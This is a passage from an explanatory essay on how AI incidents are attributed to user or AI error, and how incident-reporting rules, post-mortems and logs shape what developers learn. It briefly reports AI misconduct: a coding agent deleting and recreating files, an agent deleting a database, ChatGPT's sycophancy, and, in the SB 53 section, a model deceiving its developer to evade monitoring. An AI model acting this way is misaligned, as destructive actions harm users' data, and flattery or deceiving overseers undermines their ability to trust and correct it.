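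Five of the reports described people who were having a heart attack while a home heart monitor showed that their heart rhythm was normal. The manufacturer attributed all five to use error because it had stated on the label that the device could not detect heart attacks. The rhythm may have been normal, since the device checks for irregular heartbeats and a heart attack does not always cause one. But a frightened person can easily read "normal" as "you are fine," and at least one of the five delayed getting help. A warning on the screen might have prevented that, but the manufacturer would have had less reason to add one if it believed that use error was the cause.

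Babic and colleagues found the reverse problem, in which human mistakes look like machine failures. They examined 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Reporters had classified 857 events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths, but the written descriptions often did not match these labels. Many of the malfunctions were mistakes by users or technicians. In one, a man had put expired test strips in his glucose meter. Neither death was related to the device, and in one injury case, a heart scan missed a patient's disease because a company analyst, not the software, made a mistake.

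These categories record how bad an event was, not what caused it. To find the cause, a researcher has to read each description, and the details needed for an organizational explanation are usually missing. None of the 943 reports included the event's location, and 73% omitted whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Without such details, researchers can't tell whether failures are more common in, for example, understaffed clinics.

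Researchers disagree on how many reports there are, partly because device registers have no codes for AI, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* points out, so each team has to decide which devices to include. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counts over 1,460 reports from 2015 to 2024, about 92% of them malfunctions.

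Problems that look like user error may still be a sign of a bad product. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices. Companies recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems (39%) but only 31 of the other 872 (4%). Devices with other kinds of reported problems also had high recall rates, so much of this gap may reflect whether a device attracted complaints at all. After adjusting for other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that usage problems roughly tripled the risk of a recall, but the plausible range ran from no effect to an elevenfold increase.

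### Rules that do and do not ask for a cause

A company's bias affects its reports less if it does not have to judge the cause of an incident before filing. The clearest example is a 2021 order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Companies must report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whoever was at fault. A June 2025 amendment kept the 30-second rule but extended the deadline for serious crashes from one day to five. It also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing.

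If the Benavides crash had happened under this order, Tesla would probably have had to report it, even though the company maintained that Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash. The 30-second window also covers crashes in which the system hands control back to the driver just before impact, which is when Elish's moral crumple zone forms.

Such a rule fills the record with crashes that the AI did not cause. For example, it can include a crash in which a human driver runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light. Companies whose cars transmit data automatically also learn of more crashes than their competitors, so their products can look more dangerous. But extra reports are easier to deal with than missing ones, because investigators can exclude irrelevant crashes later.

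| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Does the reporter judge the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of the vehicles | A qualifying crash within 30 seconds of the system's use | No |
| FDA device reporting | Mainly manufacturers | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Yes, but a possible link is enough |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | A serious harm to which the AI directly or indirectly led | Yes, but a reasonable likelihood is enough |
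| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | A short list of critical safety incidents | Yes, in most cases |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link between the AI and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the developer learning of the incident, or within ten days if someone died. Indirect harm counts, so the duty still applies when a doctor chose to rely on the AI's faulty diagnosis. But a developer that sincerely blames the doctor alone could conclude that there was nothing to report.

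Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has moved to postpone the rules that define them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring and August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. Even then, the bank's 300 refusals might not qualify. They would have to breach a law that protects fundamental rights, such as one against discrimination, and self-employed people are not usually a protected group.

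California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills more than 50 people
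- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its own developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A developer must report deception even if nobody gets hurt, but has to judge how much risk it revealed. In the other cases, the developer has to connect a harm to the model or to the theft. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, and the developer is the first to decide whether it did. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses much the same definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

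Both state laws are meant for disasters, so they would not cover the Kiro outage, Deloitte's invented references or the loan refusals. A rule for ordinary workplaces might require a report whenever an AI agent had changed a system in the hour before a serious outage, whatever the cause. Amazon could still have argued that the agent's involvement was a coincidence, but it would have had to report the outage first.

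### Protecting the people who report

Aviation has tried to make reporting safer for those who do it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

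The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing its findings. The FAA does not fine or suspend people who report a violation within ten days if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and if they had no other violation in the previous five years.

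These conditions reflect what safety specialists call a just culture, in which people can report honest errors without punishment but still face punishment for recklessness. Evidence that this raises reporting comes from Denmark, where parliament passed a law in 2001 that made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, except in cases such as gross negligence. Air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the law and more than 900 in the first year under it.

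The law almost certainly brought hidden errors into the open, since controllers had not become 60 times more careless. The protection may not have been the only reason, because the same law made reporting compulsory and allowed fines for people who failed to report.

Critics object that such protection weakens accountability. A pilot can avoid a suspension by confessing quickly, and the people affected may never learn who made the mistake. The American rules partly address this objection because they exclude accidents and crimes from protection, and the FAA can still record a violation that it discovers from other evidence. But somebody has to decide which errors are honest. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues that who decides this matters more than where they draw the line. If managers decide, they can call an employee reckless whenever that suits them, and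 scapegoating continues despite the protection.

Anyone applying the idea to AI has to decide whom to protect. The loan officer knows that five minutes is too short to check a tax return. If she could say so in confidence to an outside body, the record would include a cause that the labels "AI error" and "human error" both leave out. The bank has a much weaker claim to protection. A pilot who reports an error reveals something that might otherwise stay hidden, and her own life is at stake on the next flight, whereas a bank with the same immunity could keep refusing good applicants without penalty.

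Regulators can protect employees who report incidents and still make companies pay, as long as the reports do not go through the company that will have to pay. Confidentiality for the company itself involves a harder tradeoff. California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from public-records requests, which should make developers more willing to file them, but customers then cannot check a developer's public explanation against its report to the state.

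## What developers learn from each explanation

A developer that receives an incident report still has to find the fault. Its engineers usually start by trying to reproduce the model's failure. If they succeed, they can change something, repeat the test and see whether the failure disappears.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the records this requires. The table groups the main ones and shows what the retailer in the outage example might tell the vendor under each explanation.

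| What the vendor needs | Report of "user error" | Report of "AI error" |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version and its settings | Missing | The model's name |
| The instructions from the developer and the user | Missing | Missing |
| Other inputs, such as files the agent read | Missing | Missing |
| Tool calls (the commands the agent sent to other software) | Missing | The last command |
| The agent's permissions and any human approval | The engineer's approval | Missing |
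| The outcome and what should have happened | A six-hour outage | A six-hour outage |

The retailer would probably not send the vendor the "user error" report, because it would see nothing for the vendor to fix. The "AI error" report would reach the vendor but leave out the default setting that let the agent change every server at once. The vendor might then spend months retraining a model when it could have changed the setting in a day.

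Even with a complete report, an engineer may not reproduce the failure on the first try, because a language model's output is partly random. If a flaw appears in one run out of 50, an engineer needs about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An engineer who stops after two runs could easily conclude that the user was at fault.

### Two ways to misfile 100 failures

Suppose the vendor's customers have 100 failures in a year. Model flaws cause 40 of them, and the other 60 come from things like bad settings and careless approvals. Customers tell the vendor only about the failures they attribute to the AI.

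| | Customers who tend to blame users | Customers who tend to blame the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model flaws filed as user error | 20 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Other failures filed as AI error | 6 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Reports the vendor receives | 26 | 68 |
| Reports that describe a model flaw | 20 (77%) | 38 (56%) |

If the vendor can investigate every report, it learns more from customers who blame the AI. Their 42 extra reports reveal 18 more failures from model flaws, but at two days per investigation, this takes 84 days, or nearly five days for each additional failure. If the vendor has time for only 26 investigations and cannot tell good reports from bad ones in advance, it will find about 15 such failures by investigating 26 of the 68 reports from customers who blame the AI, compared with 20 from investigating all 26 reports from customers who blame users.

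Reports that wrongly blame the AI can lead to needless changes. An engineer who can't find a fault in the model might train it to ask for confirmation more often, which slows it down for everyone and leaves the setting that caused the failure in place.

Missing half of the failures matters less if the same flaw causes several of them. If a flaw causes four failures and customers have an independent 50% chance of misfiling each one, all four go unreported only one time in 16. But customers probably make the same mistakes. If they all blame whoever approved a change, the vendor may never hear about flaws in approved changes.

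### When the model and the permissions both need repair

Many failures have more than one cause, unlike those in the example. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the boundary between AI and non-AI security incidents is hard to define when agents use other software. A harmless tool can do damage if hidden text in a document tricks the agent that controls it. An agent can also faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from an authorized user.

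Suppose an agent tries to delete something important in one task out of 1,000, and its permissions let half of those attempts succeed. In 100,000 tasks, it makes 100 attempts and 50 deletions. Retraining that prevents 90% of the attempts would reduce the deletions to 5. Tighter permissions that let only 10% of attempts succeed would reduce the deletions to 10, and doing both would reduce them to 1.

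A form that accepts only one cause will probably lead to only one of these repairs. For example, Amazon's peer-review rule and Palantir's added check for Maven limit the damage without correcting the source of the error.

OpenAI planned two kinds of repair for a fault in Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) explains that when Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again. This works unless something interrupts the agent before it recreates the file. OpenAI said it would train future models not to do this and, in the meantime, limit risky sequences of edits. If someone who had interrupted the agent had reported only "user error", the report would not have pointed developers to either repair.

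### What developers have published about their own faults

Tibo's account is a post-mortem, a written explanation of what failed and why. OpenAI began investigating because users were complaining that Codex had become worse, although its main product statistics showed nothing wrong. It found several small causes rather than a single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and repeated summaries of long conversations made the agent less accurate. A software bug also made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

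In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, outside programmer johnzfitch says OpenAI still missed a fault that first reached users on October 1, 2025, a month before the company published its findings. johnzfitch reported the fault on January 8, 2026, with its cause, measurements and a way to reproduce it, and dates the fix to the next day. The complete report apparently let OpenAI quickly fix a fault that had lasted more than three months.

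Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made similar complaints in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around its models:

- On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning so that users would wait less.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept erasing the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the agent forgetful.
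- On April 16, it told the agent to write shorter messages, which made its code worse.

Anthropic's tests did not reproduce these problems at first, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered. Anthropic credits users who sent or posted specific examples.

Anthropic also wrote that its API, through which other companies use its models directly, was unaffected. That statement protected an important product, much as xAI's statement about Grok's "underlying language model" did. But Anthropic's account is easier to test than xAI's because it gives dates and mechanisms. It also calls the March 4 change "the wrong tradeoff," admitting a bad decision and not just a bug.

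Some faults are in the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins in unrelated answers. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the scoring system in that training gave higher marks to answers that mentioned such creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The mentions then spread to answers without that personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

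An earlier failure shows that user feedback can cause a model flaw. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because test users liked it. The company therefore gave both a technical and an organizational explanation. It withdrew the update within days and said it would let such concerns from testers block future releases.

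According to the theory section, vendors would admit serious flaws mainly when outsiders already had the evidence. All four post-mortems fit that prediction, since they followed complaints from users. But none involved a large loss for a particular customer, and the goblins were mostly harmless. Developers may be less open about a flaw that has destroyed someone's database.

### Reports from outside researchers

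Researchers who find a flaw often don't know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most asked only for the model's name or left other details to an open text box. Developers told the team that they also need to know which version the person used and how they accessed it, because the same model may run on a website, through an API or inside another company's product.

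Different companies' models can share a flaw, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Their system, FLARE-AI, can send one report to several developers and databases. The person filing the report first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. None of these questions is about who was at fault, so the person doesn't have to choose between "user error" and "AI error."

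FLARE-AI has only six required fields, which makes reporting easier, but many reports will probably still omit tool calls and permissions. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Researchers may also fear legal trouble for testing a company's product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a safe harbor, which would protect people who test AI systems in good faith.

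### Reviews without punishment

Software companies have their own version of just culture, called the blameless post-mortem. Staff describe what they did and what they knew at the time, and managers promise not to punish them for honest mistakes. John Allspaw popularized the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google's engineers later recommended it in a widely read handbook.

There is little good evidence that blameless post-mortems prevent failures. Industry surveys have linked better software delivery to workplaces that respond to failure by asking questions, but successful teams may find it easier to be forgiving. There is somewhat better evidence that reducing blame encourages reporting. In the 1990s, the organizational psychologist Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that the better-led ones recorded more medication errors, apparently because their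 nurses were more willing to discuss them. The rise in reports from Danish air traffic controllers is consistent with this. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend safe ways to report near misses involving AI, but did not test any.

The practice could also bias reports about AI. If employees avoid naming a colleague, the agent becomes the easiest thing to blame, and the developer gets more false reports. A company can reduce this risk by recording the agent's permissions and instructions, and the reviewer's workload, after every failure, whatever the suspected cause.

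### Calling the AI an employee

A developer also depends on its customers' staff to notice errors. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues tested whether people check an AI's work less carefully when their company calls it an employee. Wiles works at Boston University, and her co-authors work for Boston Consulting Group, which could gain business from companies worried about how they manage AI.

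The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organization listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. In the experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to check the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

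Across the whole sample, the label did not reliably affect any of the main outcomes. It mattered only for managers whose organizations already had AI agents on their org charts. The table shows the results for that group, with the AI-employee figures calculated from the estimated effects.

| Outcome | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | 72% |
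| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

If 23% of the final sample belonged to this group, each label had only about 60 people, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. The researchers checked whether company size, industry or managers' use of AI explained the pattern and found that none did.

Publicity for the study often omitted that the effect was confined to a minority of managers. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention this limit, and neither does Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026). HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* does report that the label barely affected most managers.

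The experiment rewarded managers who requested another review after catching fewer than half of the errors and penalized those who requested one after catching more. Managers who thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts did worse at finding errors, so some of them were probably right to ask, although Matthew Kropp of BCG told Rogelberg that the requests amounted to "passing the buck."

If the effect is real, developers will hear about fewer errors from companies that treat AI as staff. The people who do report errors may also blame the AI too readily. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes an organization with an agent called Kevin, where people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" That question is useful if someone then checks Kevin's instructions and permissions.

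### Public blame as a warning

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that organizations should learn from public blame of AI, even though an AI cannot be morally responsible. They divide it into three types:

- **Ignorance:** People say they don't understand how the system works, which suggests that someone needs to make it more transparent.
- **Diminished control:** People say the system overruled them or left them no choice, which suggests that it has taken too much authority from humans.
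- **Condemnation:** People say the system did something that nobody should allow, which suggests that it broke a shared moral or safety rule and that a technical fix may not be enough.

The second type would be useful at the bank. If loan officers complained that the system wouldn't let them disagree, an investigator would soon find the page of justification they had to write. In the UnitedHealth case, which Killoran and Park use as their main example, similar staff complaints would be a reason to examine the company's pay and discipline records.

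Their article is an opinion piece and does not test whether the type of blame predicts the type of fault. The complaints about Claude Code offer a partial test. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concludes that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. Public blame was therefore a good sign that something was wrong, but it did little to help locate the fault. Users' specific examples led engineers to a bug in how the software stored old reasoning, which none of the three types of blame would have done.

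Blame may also depend more on publicity than on faults. Suppose a product fails 1,000 times a month and 5% of those failures lead to a public complaint, for a total of 50. If a news story raises that share to 20%, complaints rise to 200 even though the product has not changed. Publicity can also affect whom or what people blame, as the early suspicion of Claude after the Minab strike suggests.

A lack of complaints can be just as misleading, because people like the bank's refused applicants may never learn of the error. A developer can use public blame to decide what to investigate, but it should not use the number of complaints to estimate how often its model fails.

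### What a developer's own logs can correct

A developer can estimate the number of model failures from biased reports if it knows how biased they are. Let *N* be the total number of failures and *R* the number that customers report as AI errors. Let *m* be the share of model failures that customers file as user error, and *w* the share of other failures that they file as AI error. The number of model failures is then

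*F* = (*R* − *wN*) / (1 − *m* − *w*)

The formula gives (26 − 10) / 0.4 = 40 for the customers who tend to blame users, and (68 − 50) / 0.45 = 40 for those who tend to blame the AI. But the developer can't learn *m* and *w* from the reports. Someone neutral would have to investigate a random sample of all failures, including those that customers blamed on their own staff. Even then, the formula doesn't show which of the unreported failures came from the model.

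Once OpenAI understood the language-switching bug, it could use logs to estimate how many sessions the bug had affected, including those of users who never complained. One good report can therefore make up for many missing ones, as long as the flaw leaves a recognizable trace. Developers can easily search for a strange word or a sudden switch to Korean, but a wrong credit score leaves no such trace to search for.

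Developers often don't keep or see the records they would need. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers contracts under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. These limits protect trade secrets, medical records and private conversations, but when an explanation is slow or false, evidence can be deleted before anyone looks for it. West Midlands Police took six weeks to acknowledge that the invented football match had come from Copilot, and by then a 30-day log would have been deleted.

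Some information never reaches the developer. The user may be the only one who knows which accounts and permissions the agent had or what software was on the computer. To reconstruct the PocketOS deletion, an investigator would probably need records from Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS itself. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines may send the developer no records.

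Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a limited period, and longer when an incident needs investigation or when failures are likely or could be severe. Incident reports could include edited logs, while investigators of serious cases could see the full versions. Their access would also help when the developer has a motive to read its logs selectively. In the outage example, the vendor could use its logs to show that the engineer approved the change within seconds, without mentioning its own default setting. The retailer could check that account only if it had access to the same logs.
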